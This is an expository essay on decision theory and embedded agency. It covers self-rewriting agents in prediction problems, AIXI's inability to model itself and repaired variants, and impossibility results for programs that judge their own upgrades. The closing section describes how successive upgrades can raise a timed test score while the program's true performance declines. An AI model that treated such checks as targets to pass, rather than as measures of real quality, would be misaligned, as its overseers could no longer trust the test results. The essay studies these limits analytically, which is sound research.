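Suppose the agent cares only about money and hears about the game before the toss. It conditionalizes, so if it sees tails, it will be certain of tails. Only the payoffs for tails will then matter, so it will refuse to pay. It knows this in advance and knows that the predictor does too, so it expects to gain nothing. If it can first rewrite itself to pay, and the predictor bases its prediction on the rewritten program, its expected gain rises to $4,950. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept the rewrite.

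In the chess example, the agent could make each choice when it arose, because the best plan at the start was still best at every later point. Here the best plan includes paying on tails, but the agent won't want to pay once the coin has landed tails. The assumption of modification independence also fails, since what happens on heads depends on what the agent's policy would do on tails.

If the predictor is right with probability q, an agent that pays expects 5,000q − 50 and one that refuses expects 5,000(1 − q). Paying is the better policy whenever q is above 50.5%, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance.

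The agent doesn't have to alter its program either. Nesov suggests that it could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if it refuses to pay, so that paying would be cheaper than refusing if the coin lands tails. In Nesov's version, though, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, when it is too late to sign a contract or rewrite its program.

The rewrite makes the agent richer but not more accurate. After tails, the old agent and the new one both give tails a probability of 1, and both know that paying the $100 will get them nothing. The only difference is that the new agent pays. A different rewrite could also make the agent pay, by keeping its credence in heads at 50% whatever it saw, but this would raise its Brier penalty from 0 to 0.25 and earn no more money than the first rewrite.

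Whether the rewrite is worth making depends on which predictors the agent expects to meet. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If the agent has a probability p of meeting the second being and otherwise meets the first, an agent that would pay the first being expects $4,950(1 − p), and one that would refuse expects $10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

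*Embedded Agency* contains a card game with the same structure and no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If the card is low, she would like to show it, because she would then lose nothing. But Bob knows she reasons this way, so when she hides a card he will be sure it is high, and she will lose a dollar. On average she loses 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 50% and she loses only 25 cents. Before the draw she would want to commit to never showing her card, although she would regret the commitment if she drew a low one.

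### Is it rational to pay?

Philosophers disagree about what the agent should do if it sees tails and has made no commitment. Those who favor refusing argue that the agent now knows paying will cost it $100 and gain it nothing. Allan Gibbard and William Harper defended a similar verdict in a related problem, arguing that people who get rich because a predictor rewards irrationality are still irrational.

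That problem is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One box always holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) acknowledge that most people think it rational to take both boxes, since the agent can see what is in them. They reply with a story by Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying, but many people think he should pay anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares consider leaving the $1,000 behind equivalent to paying the driver, so they distrust intuitions that change with the framing.

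The two main versions of expected utility theory are causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory, which values it by what it would indicate. Both recommend taking both transparent boxes once the agent can see them, but beforehand both recommend a binding commitment to take only the full box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calculates that if the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that makes this commitment expects $990,010, compared with about $11,000 without it.

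Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about a rewrite if the predictor has already made its prediction. A causal decision theorist would see no point in the rewrite, because it could not change the prediction. An evidential decision theorist who has not yet seen the boxes would still make it, because doing so would be evidence that the predictor had foreseen it. So a causal agent that rewrites itself today prepares only for predictions made after the rewrite.

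Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, asks whether it counts against a decision theory that people who follow it do badly when they can't bind themselves. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had said that it does not. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another, each half the size of the last. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, because a single piece never changes whether the total is infinite. So she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get almost 1. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that the ability to bind oneself is useful, but that lacking it is not irrational.

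The Eden case involves no predictor, so it is a different exception to Everitt and colleagues' theorem. Whether Eve is expelled depends on her entire infinite series of choices, and no finite part of the series determines the outcome. The theorem's discounting assumption rules this case out by limiting how much can depend on the distant future.

Meacham rejects this defence because giving Eve a way to bind herself only puts her in an easier situation, which doesn't excuse bad advice in her actual one. Meacham prefers self-recommending decision rules, which rate the behaviour they lead to as highly as any alternative. This is like Lewis's immodesty, applied to choices instead of estimates. Neither causal nor evidential decision theory always passes this test, even for an agent that expects to conditionalize, keep its utilities and follow the theory.

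Meacham describes an alternative, cohesive decision theory, which recommends the act that the agent would have wanted to bind itself to, judged by its initial credences. An agent who follows it will pay on tails without having made any commitment. Several people objected that an agent should do what seems reasonable on its present credences. Meacham answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility on those credences. The answer is fair, but it gives little reason to hand over $100 to an agent who has seen the coin land tails and cares only about its own money.

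Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend acting as one would have committed oneself to act. They point out that commitments take foresight and often money, so a rule that doesn't need them is better. They add that a rational agent should never expect free information to make it worse off, whereas an ordinary updater would rather not see into the boxes. This second argument is weaker because Good's theorem about free evidence assumes that looking does not change what the acts would achieve. Here the contents of the boxes depend on what the agent would do after looking.

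Updateless decision theory is a similar proposal. Demski and Garrabrant describe it in *Embedded Agency* as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to, and they object that it makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. An ideal Bayesian agent can foresee them, because its prior covers every possibility it will ever consider, but a person cannot. Choosing a whole policy at once does not by itself make an agent updateless, because an agent that chooses its policy after seeing tails, using its new credences, will still refuse.

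According to all these theories, paying is the better policy before the toss if the prediction has not yet been made. If refusing on tails is rational, an ideal agent that hears about the game in time can improve itself by its own standards by rewriting its policy. The rewrite would add nothing if paying is rational, because an ideal agent would pay anyway.

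## AIXI, an ideal agent with no model of itself

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent turns down harmful rewrites because it can predict how each one would change its behaviour. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a formal standard for general intelligence, cannot make that prediction. It starts with a prior over every world that a program could produce and plans perfectly by that prior, but none of those worlds contains AIXI.

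### A prior over programs

AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI outputs an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI assumes that the environment is a program that reads actions and prints percepts. It doesn't know which program, so it considers all of them and gives each a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight, so simple worlds start out more probable than complicated ones. Ray Solomonoff proposed this prior in 1964 for predicting sequences, and Hutter adapted it to programs that take actions as input. The probability of a series of percepts e, given a series of actions a, is

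ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum covers every program p that prints e₁…eₜ when it reads a₁…aₜ. A program must print each percept before it reads the next action, so later actions can't affect earlier percepts. When a new percept arrives, AIXI conditionalizes on it, which removes the programs that would have printed something else. Hutter also allows for environments that involve chance, by averaging over probabilistic environments instead of programs, and the two versions agree to within a constant factor.

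AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step m:

argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last part multiplies the total reward of each possible future by its probability. Each Σ adds up these values over the possible percepts at one step, and each max picks the best action at that step given everything AIXI would have seen by then. Working backwards gives the value of each action available now.

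Suppose AIXI has a red and a blue button and two steps left, and only two programs fit its experience so far. One is 12 bits long and the other is 15, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter. In both programs, pressing red gives a reward of 1. In the shorter program, blue does nothing. In the longer one, the first press of blue gives no reward but turns on a light, and the next press gives 19. If AIXI presses blue first, there is an 8/9 chance that no light comes on and it then presses red for 1, and a 1/9 chance that the light comes on and it presses blue again for 19. The expected total is 8/9 + 19/9 = 3, while pressing red twice gives 2, so AIXI tries the blue button. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because its plan already counts the value of what it might learn.

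The length of a program depends on the programming language. The choice of language changes the error bounds of Solomonoff's predictor only by a constant, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. For example, if the shortest programs in a language describe worlds that give no more reward once the agent opens a door, AIXI might never open one, and so never find out that doors are harmless.

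### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

No program can compute AIXI's predictions. If one could, we could write a second program that ignores all actions and prints a string of digits, each time choosing whichever of 0 and 1 the first program assigns the lower probability. Suppose the second program is 1,000 bits long. It is one of AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI must give its output a probability of at least 2^(−1000), however long the output gets. But each digit had a probability of at most 1/2 when it appeared, so the first 1,001 digits have a joint probability of at most 2^(−1001). These bounds contradict each other, so the first program cannot exist.

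Oakes used the same trick against forecasters, but the outcome was different because a forecaster may give no weight to the weather that defeats her predictions. AIXI gives some weight to every computable sequence, so no computable sequence can keep defeating its predictions, but this makes AIXI itself uncomputable.

The practical obstacle is the halting problem, since a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print the next percept. Running more and more programs for longer and longer brings the estimates toward the right values, but one never knows how close they are. Mathematicians call such values limit-computable.

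Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment it considers, so it does not consider any world in which a machine runs AIXI. The theorems that guarantee a Bayesian agent will learn to predict its world do not apply to AIXI in such a world, because they require the agent to give the true world a positive prior probability, known as a grain of truth.

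Making AIXI computable doesn't solve this problem. The computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per turn. AIXItl itself needs roughly t × 2^l steps per turn, so if l is 20, it runs about a million times longer than any program it can consider.

AIXI's calculations also don't include a prediction of its own behaviour. Wyeth (2025) writes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, "For AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction." The planning formula assigns probabilities to future percepts but takes a maximum over future actions, so AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at each later step.

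### A robot in a radioactive room

Wyeth illustrates the problem with an example from Samuel Alexander. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site where some rooms contain enough radiation to flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Wyeth says AIXI would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly.

Suppose cleaning the room is worth 10 and cleaning the corridor 3. The robot has entered the room 20 times, and on 15 of those visits the radiation made it spin its wheels and earn nothing. Its memory records that it spun its wheels, so AIXI correctly learns that spinning earns nothing and cleaning earns 10. It plans to clean next time, so it values entering at 10 and goes in. If it had predicted its behaviour from its record, it would have valued entering at 0.25 × 10, or 2.5, and stayed in the corridor.

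Now suppose an engineer offers the robot radiation shielding at a cost of 1. AIXI turns it down because it calculates that the room is worth 10 without shielding and 9 with it. In fact, the shielding would raise the robot's earnings from 2.5 to 9. AIXI rejects this large improvement even though its Bayesian planning is flawless, and more experience of the room won't change its decision. Similarly, AIXI assigns no value to an upgrade to its decision-making, because it already expects to make the best possible decision at every step.

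AIXI can represent some kinds of damage. Its hypotheses include worlds that stop responding to its actions and give no reward from then on, so it can learn to avoid a switch that disconnects its motors. But it can't represent that it will choose badly, so it matters where a fault occurs. If the radiation affected the wires to the wheels, the robot's memory would record that it chose to clean and got no reward, and AIXI would learn that the room is a poor place to work.

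Wyeth and Hutter used this observation to develop a repaired version of AIXI, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step, the agent recalculates what it would have chosen at each earlier step and replaces the actions in its history with those choices. In this revised history, the robot chose to clean 20 times and was rewarded 5 times. It therefore treats the flipped bits as a fact about the room, values entering at 2.5, and would give up some reward for shielding.

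In an older example by Nate Soares, AIXI has a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or run a very long computation that cracks the box and wins all ten. But a thermometer in the box triggers the destruction of everything if the agent's computer gets too hot. Soares argued that AIXI could never recognize the danger, because it doesn't model itself as running on hardware. Wyeth disagrees, arguing that if an approximation of AIXI controls which computations it runs, it can learn from experience that some of them produce heat, just as it learns the effects of any other action. The example supports Soares's point better if the heat makes the agent's own decisions go wrong.

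Another suggestion is to connect the agent's output to its own source code, so that it can at least change itself. A commenter on *Failures of an embodied AIXI* expected that AIXItl would then quickly make itself useless, because it would start with no idea how its actions affect its code, and its first experiments might break it permanently. The commenter added that any agent without detailed knowledge of its surroundings would have the same problem.

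### Predicting one's own actions

The obvious remedy is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, including the agent's actions, as if one program had produced all of it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It still plans its future actions, but it treats its past and present actions as evidence about which world it is in.

No program generates joint AIXI's actions, and this can spoil its predictions of everything else. Wyeth and Hutter show this with a world in which the reward always equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's prior gives to the correct rewards shrinks to zero as the sequence goes on. Under AIXI's own prior, that probability never falls below the weight of the short program that copies each action. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the bad sequences. A partial remedy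 is to rescale the predictions so that they add up to 1, which they otherwise don't because the prior leaves some probability for programs that stop printing. Joint AIXI then learns every deterministic world, whatever actions it takes. Whether something similar holds for worlds that involve chance is an open question.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) separates an agent's beliefs about its environment from its beliefs about its own policy. The agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture of hypotheses for each, and updates the first on its percepts and the second on its actions. To value an action, it estimates how much reward would follow if it took that action now and then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest value.

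The idea comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which search many moves ahead and also train a network to predict which move the search will pick. Self-AIXI searches only one step ahead and relies on its predictions for the rest, but it can still come to plan far into the future. Once it has learned to predict its own one-step planning, searching one more step gives it two steps of planning. It then learns to predict that as well, and so on. Catt and colleagues tested rough approximations of both agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI version outperformed the AIXI version in three and matched it in two.

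Self-AIXI can also notice its own faults. It would learn that it usually ends up spinning its wheels in the radioactive room, so it would stay out.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but the proof needs two assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among the policies it considers, and they give no example in which this is true. The other is a technical condition they call "sensible off-policy", which they conjecture holds outside a few exotic cases.

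### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

The first assumption leads to the same contradiction that makes AIXI uncomputable. An agent cannot correctly predict every policy on its list if the list includes policies that consult the agent's predictions and do the opposite.

A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program give output A with a probability greater than p?", where the program may consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer yes or no, with any odds.

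A program could query the oracle about whether the program is more than 50% likely to output A, then output B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes, because the program would never output A, and wrong if it always answered no, because the program would always output A. If it answered yes 70% of the time, the program would output A only 30% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. The oracle must therefore answer yes half the time. The program then outputs A with a probability of exactly 50%, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. If the threshold were 70% instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time.

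A program can find another program's probabilities by asking a series of such questions, each halving the range of possible values. Ten questions narrow a probability to a range about 0.001 wide. If a program might run for ever without an output, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs, so that every program's probabilities add up to one.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, but their proof didn't show how to construct one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) then described one that is limit-computable, which means an ordinary computer can approximate it, though there is no general way to tell how close the approximation is.

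The problem in their title comes from game theory. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and otherwise the second wins. If each player tries to simulate the other, the simulations never end. A Bayesian player would like a list of possible opponents that is long enough to be realistic and includes Bayesian players like itself that use the same list. For more than twenty years, only very restricted lists were known to work, and several theorems seemed to rule out larger ones.

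*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller solution. Its list contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all ordinary computable strategies and the best responses of players who use the list. The earlier theorems don't apply, because they assume that a player could always replace a randomised strategy with a similar deterministic one. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up choosing heads or tails with roughly equal probability, as in the standard game-theoretic solution.

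They also prove that Self-AIXI's policy is on its own list if it uses such an oracle and breaks ties at random, which establishes the first of the two missing assumptions. They do not address the other, "sensible off-policy". They admit that giving all the players in a game the same oracle is hard to justify. This matters less for a single agent, which can reasonably use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its surroundings.

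Wyeth's own agent combines this with the idea behind joint AIXI. It has a single prior over whole histories, in which the hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle. It looks only one step ahead, calculating its expected total reward for each available action given its history. The agent's own policy is one of these programs, so it avoids joint AIXI's problem and the standard theorems about learning apply.

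If radiation sometimes changes the agent's actions, and a program with the oracle could describe how, the agent learns to predict what it will actually do. Wyeth adds that the agent's estimates for each action become accurate if every action always has some small chance of happening.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, independently developed agents with a single set of beliefs about themselves and the world. They emphasise a different benefit, that such an agent can learn about others from its own choices. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent expects the copy to match its choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3 − 2q, so it should cooperate whenever q is above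 75%. Self-AIXI does not reason this way because it never treats its own actions as evidence about its environment.

Wyeth thinks the difference matters less when both agents use a reflective oracle. Each agent's prior then gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other's prior gives it. So Self-AIXI can in time learn to predict as if it were part of the world, and Wyeth's agent can learn to predict as if it were separate from the world.

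### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its own actions can get stuck in a way that AIXI cannot. In an example Wyeth credits to a writer called Diffractor, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, so its best plan is to jump in and swim. But once in the water it could also choose to sink, and it would much rather stay on the first island than drown.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10, staying is worth 8 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI values jumping at 10, because its plan assumes that it will pick the better option once it is in the water. An agent that gives itself a 70% chance of swimming values jumping at 7, so it stays on the shore. Its 70% estimate is wrong, because in the water it would compare 10 with 0 and swim every time. But it never jumps, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate.

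AIXI's confidence is no more justified than the other agent's doubt. AIXI would still jump even if cold water did make its decisions go wrong 30% of the time.

| | AIXI | Agent that expects to swim 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always swims once in the water | 10 | 8 |
| Sinks 30% of the time | 7 | 8 |

An agent built to assume that it will carry out its plans does better if the assumption is true, but can't discover if it is false. An agent that learns about itself from experience can discover its faults, but may also believe it has faults that it doesn't. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

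In this example, the agent fails the "sensible off-policy" condition used in Catt and colleagues' proof. The condition requires that, after an action the agent avoids, its predicted behaviour falls short of the best by no more than some multiple of the shortfall after the action it takes. Once the agent has decided to stay, it has nothing more to lose, so the shortfall is zero. After a jump the shortfall would be 3, because the agent expects 7 and could get 10, and no multiple of zero reaches 3. To satisfy the condition, the agent would already have to know that it would swim. Wyeth says that the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion.

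### How much self-trust is enough

Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a simpler one. The proposed theorem was that in a deterministic world, an agent will choose nearly as well as possible if it is confident enough that it knows how the world works and that it will keep choosing by its own rule. If the theorem held, an agent that improves each choice and expects to keep doing so would need no further guarantee.

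Wyeth later added a note to the post saying that the theorem is broken. The proof assumes that the agent values each action at nearly what it would earn by taking that action and then making the best later choices, but the agent may undervalue actions it never takes. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

The swimmer example shows why high confidence isn't enough. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it is working properly. It believes that a working agent would stay on the shore, and that a faulty one would jump half the time and then almost always drown. To evaluate jumping, the agent has to assume that it jumps. Only a faulty agent would do that, so under this assumption it is certainly faulty and will almost certainly drown. It therefore stays on the shore, as it believed a working agent would. It would also stay if its doubt were only one in a million.

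Jumping could also be self-confirming. If working agents always jump, a jump is slight evidence that the agent is working properly, and the agent values it at about 9.95. The agent's beliefs about itself therefore have two consistent solutions, and one of them leaves it worse off by 2. Wyeth suggests that a "cooperative" oracle might repair the theorem, presumably by selecting the better solution.

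An agent that did not treat the action it was considering as evidence about itself would avoid this problem. It would value jumping at 0.99 × 10, or 9.9. One of Catt and colleagues' formulas for Self-AIXI works this way, although Wyeth and colleagues think this was unintended. This approach would not help an agent that gives itself only a 70% chance of swimming.

Nobody seems to have repaired the theorem. The post still carried the warning in May 2026, and none of the posts Wyeth had published by mid-August 2026 has a title announcing a new proof.

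Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, come closest to a repair by changing Self-AIXI so that it chooses at random on a small fraction of its turns. They prove, without the "sensible off-policy" condition, that its choices eventually come close to the best possible. They still assume that the agent's policy is on its own list of policies, which a reflective oracle can ensure.

Random choices help because the agent can no longer assume there are actions it would never take. Suppose it chooses at random on a tenth of its turns, so that a working agent jumps by accident 5% of the time and, after jumping, swims 95% of the time. If the agent is 99% sure that it works properly, a jump now lowers its confidence only to 91%, so it values jumping at about 8.6 and jumps on purpose. An agent with more serious doubts would choose to stay on the shore at first. But if it got the same choice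 every day, and someone pulled it out whenever it sank, it would slowly learn from its accidental jumps that it can swim.

The proof depends on these accidents happening often enough. With two possible actions, any series of three has at least a 1 in 8,000 chance, so the agent's predictions about what would follow can't stay badly wrong forever. Longer series are much rarer, and the agent may take a very long time to learn about them.

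Random experiments are a poor way to learn about fatal mistakes, because an experiment can kill the agent. The swimmer who stayed at home avoided that risk. The guarantee doesn't rule out such deaths, since it only compares the agent's later choices with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. An agent that has drowned has no better choices left, so it meets the standard. Catt and colleagues mention an earlier result that agents meeting some strong standards of this kind are certain to die.

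Wyeth's theorem is about a different agent, which has a single prior over actions and percepts, and Kim and Lee's proof does not cover that agent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this type come to plan as well as possible, but the proof needs extra assumptions about the agents' priors. They also construct a case in which Self-AIXI never plans that well, because its prior underestimates how well it will act.

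All of these agents still have unlimited computing power. Wyeth has given up on using the theory of AIXI to study agents with limited computing power, because an agent like AIXI would never need a calculator or a notepad. Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how even an AIXI with a reflective oracle would treat repeated self-improvement. Such an agent could recognize the value of radiation shielding but would have no use for a faster processor.

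## A program that reads its own code and judges its own upgrades

AIXI has no model of itself, and the repaired versions of it learn about themselves by observing what they do. An ordinary program can learn about itself more directly, by reading its own code. But it may still be unable to work out what it will do, or whether a proposed change to its code would be an improvement, even though the code and the input together determine everything it does.

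### A program that contains its own description

It isn't obvious that a program can contain a complete description of itself. A program that prints some text normally includes that text plus an instruction to print it, so it is longer than what it prints. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, which also works in English:

Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

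Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction. The quoted part describes the rest, which explains how to produce the quoted part.

A quine is a program that prints its own text. *Recursion Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2025) builds one from two parts, A and B. Part B takes the text of any program M and outputs the text of a longer program, which writes out M's text and then runs M on it. Part A writes out B's text. When A runs and then B runs on A's output, B receives its own text, so it outputs the text of a program that writes out B's text and then runs B on it, which is the same program as A followed by B.

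Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can use its own text in any computable way. Under his second recursion theorem, every computable procedure f that takes a program's text and an input x has a corresponding program z. Given x, z does what f does with z's own text and x.

The proof is short. Let S(t, y) be the text of the program you get by fixing the first input of program t at y. Let e be a program that takes t and x and computes f(S(t, t), x). Let z be S(e, e). Running z on x is the same as running e on e and x, which gives f(S(e, e), x), or f(z, x). Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, reports that when students once asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he said he just "fiddled around".

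A programmer can therefore write as if there were an instruction, which Hadzilacos calls "GetSelf", that fetches the program's own text. So even an agent that lives inside its world can have a complete description of itself, as long as it has room to write it out.

The theorem also limits any general method of improvement. For every computable rule for rewriting programs, some program behaves exactly the same after the rewrite. For example, suppose a program is better if it outputs a larger number, and the rule turns each program into one that runs the original and adds 1 to the result. This improves every program that outputs a number, but it doesn't change the behavior of a program that runs forever.

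### Knowing the code without knowing the answer

A program that has its own text can't find out what it will do by simulating itself in full. The simulated program would also start by simulating itself, and so would the program inside that simulation, so the original would never answer. If it stopped the simulation after a fixed number of steps, it might learn only how its computation begins.

No cleverer method works in every case either. Suppose a program, the announcer, can take the text of any program that answers yes or no and correctly announce the answer before the program gives it. We can then write a program that fetches its own text, runs the announcer on it, and gives the opposite answer. The announcement is wrong, so no such announcer exists. For the same reason, no program can always announce its own answer in advance if it can act on the announcement. Oakes used a similar argument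 against weather forecasters.

The argument works only if the program can finish running the announcer before it answers. Someone else can predict this contrary program by running a copy of it and reading the answer, because the program never receives that prediction. A program can also make its announcements come true by always doing what it announced, but then the announcement is a decision rather than a prediction.

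### Approving every good upgrade and no bad one

A program that judges upgrades faces the same difficulty. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and colleagues consider a checker that takes the text of the current program, p, and of a proposed replacement, q, and always halts after either approving or rejecting q. The checker is sound if it approves only improvements, and complete if it approves every improvement. A checker that rejects everything is sound, and one that approves everything is complete, but Moser and colleagues prove that no checker can be both sound and complete.

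The measure of quality is simple. A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that always outputs 0, so its score is 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a candidate q that obtains its own code, runs the checker on p and q, and outputs 0 if the checker approves q and 1 if the checker rejects it.

If the checker approves q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the checker has approved a bad upgrade. If the checker rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so the checker has rejected a good one. The checker always halts, so it must make one of these mistakes.

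The same proof works for any measure of quality that depends only on a program's outputs and ranks at least one possible behaviour above another. Such measures include a program's success rate on a set of tasks and its expected reward in a game. They don't include speed, because two programs with the same outputs can take different amounts of time. But a checker that looked for faster programs would also have to confirm that their outputs were still right, and no general test can do that.

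The theorem applies to agents that have to compute their verdicts. An ideal Bayesian agent is exempt because it is logically omniscient and so knows what every program outputs. It is not a program, so no candidate can run it and do the opposite of its verdict.

Even for those agents, the loss in this example is small. If the checker rejects q, then q outputs 1, and the checker can still approve a one-line program with the same behaviour.

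A searcher that must choose from a list of proposals can't avoid failure this way. Moser and colleagues give the searcher the current program, p, and the text of a program that generates proposals. The searcher must return an improvement if the list contains one, and otherwise may report that it found none. They construct a list in which the first proposal is q and all the others are p. Here, q runs the searcher on the list, outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and outputs 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher picks q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p. If the searcher picks p or reports that it found no improvement, then q outputs 1, and the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list.

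Letting the checker toss coins does not help. Suppose a randomised checker always halts and, for any pair of programs, gives the wrong verdict with a probability of at most 1/3. An ordinary program could run through every possible series of tosses (1,024 for ten tosses) and approve q whenever at least half of them led to approval. This program would never be wrong, which contradicts the theorem. The reflective oracles described earlier avoid contradictions by answering at random with even odds, but a checker that did so would be wrong half the time on exactly these candidates.

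Hiding the checker's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists. If the checker has a memory, each state of that memory has its own bad candidate. Moser and colleagues say their theorems don't apply to a checker that consults a human, because such a checker is not a computable procedure. That doesn't show that a human would do better, since some candidate would defeat any method of judging upgrades that a program could carry out, even if a human used it.

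### How much Rice's theorem already gave

Most of this follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. He showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For a fixed current program p, "better than p" is such a property, so no checker can be both sound and complete.

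Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. They say they add an explicit bad candidate, the result about searching, and an account of when the guarantees hold again.

The bad candidate is only a small addition, since Hadzilacos uses the same construction to prove Rice's theorem for undergraduates. His program gives its own text to the supposed decider for a property. If the decider reports that the program has the property, the program behaves like one that lacks it, and otherwise it behaves like one that has it.

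The search result also follows directly from Rice's theorem. A searcher that met both requirements could decide whether any program q is better than a program p that outputs 0. Given a list that starts with q and then repeats p forever, it would return q if and only if q was better. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide this for every q.

They also show that a checker that, like the Gödel machine, approves an upgrade only with a proof must miss infinitely many improvements. A program could list every upgrade such a checker would approve by going through all possible proofs. But no program can list every improvement, because some upgrades are improvements only because the current program never halts. If the checker missed only finitely many improvements, a program could list them all by adding the missing ones to the list of approved upgrades.

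### Tests with a time limit

The guarantees hold again if the checker measures only what a program does within a fixed time, for example by giving a score of 1 only if the program outputs 1 within T steps. Moser and colleagues describe a searcher that considers the first B proposals, limits the time for generating each one, runs each for T steps, and returns the first that scores higher than the current program. This searcher always halts, returns only programs that score higher, and finds an improvement if the first B proposals include one and all B are generated within the time limit.

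If the searcher considers 100 proposals and allows 1,000 steps to generate each one and 1,000 steps to run it, it needs at most about 200,000 steps. The contrary candidate is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the searcher before it could do the opposite of what the searcher decides. That takes more than 1,000 steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

The limits don't have to be the same for every program, as long as the searcher can compute them in advance. The method also extends to agents that interact with an environment, if the numbers of steps, actions and observations are finite, each action has a time limit, and the probabilities and rewards are exact fractions. But it can take a lot of computation. With two possible observations at each of 20 steps, it has to check about a million histories.

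The searcher guarantees only a better score on the timed test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of upgrades that raise this score every time, even though the program gets worse. The table shows a version with ten tasks. The test score counts correct answers given within the time limit, and the true score counts all correct answers, however long they take.

| Upgrades so far | Correct in time (test score) | Correct but late | Wrong | All correct answers (true score) |
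|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each upgrade speeds up one slow answer but makes another slow answer wrong. The test doesn't detect the loss because it already counted slow answers as failures. None of these programs refers to itself or is designed to deceive the checker, so stopping contrary candidates doesn't prevent this kind of decline.

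Whether the last program is worse depends on what the answers are for. If nobody can use an answer that arrives after the time limit, the test measures the right thing and the program has improved. If late answers are still useful, Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would show that even the first upgrade lost an answer. They don't know how fast the programs could get worse if the program proposing upgrades adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

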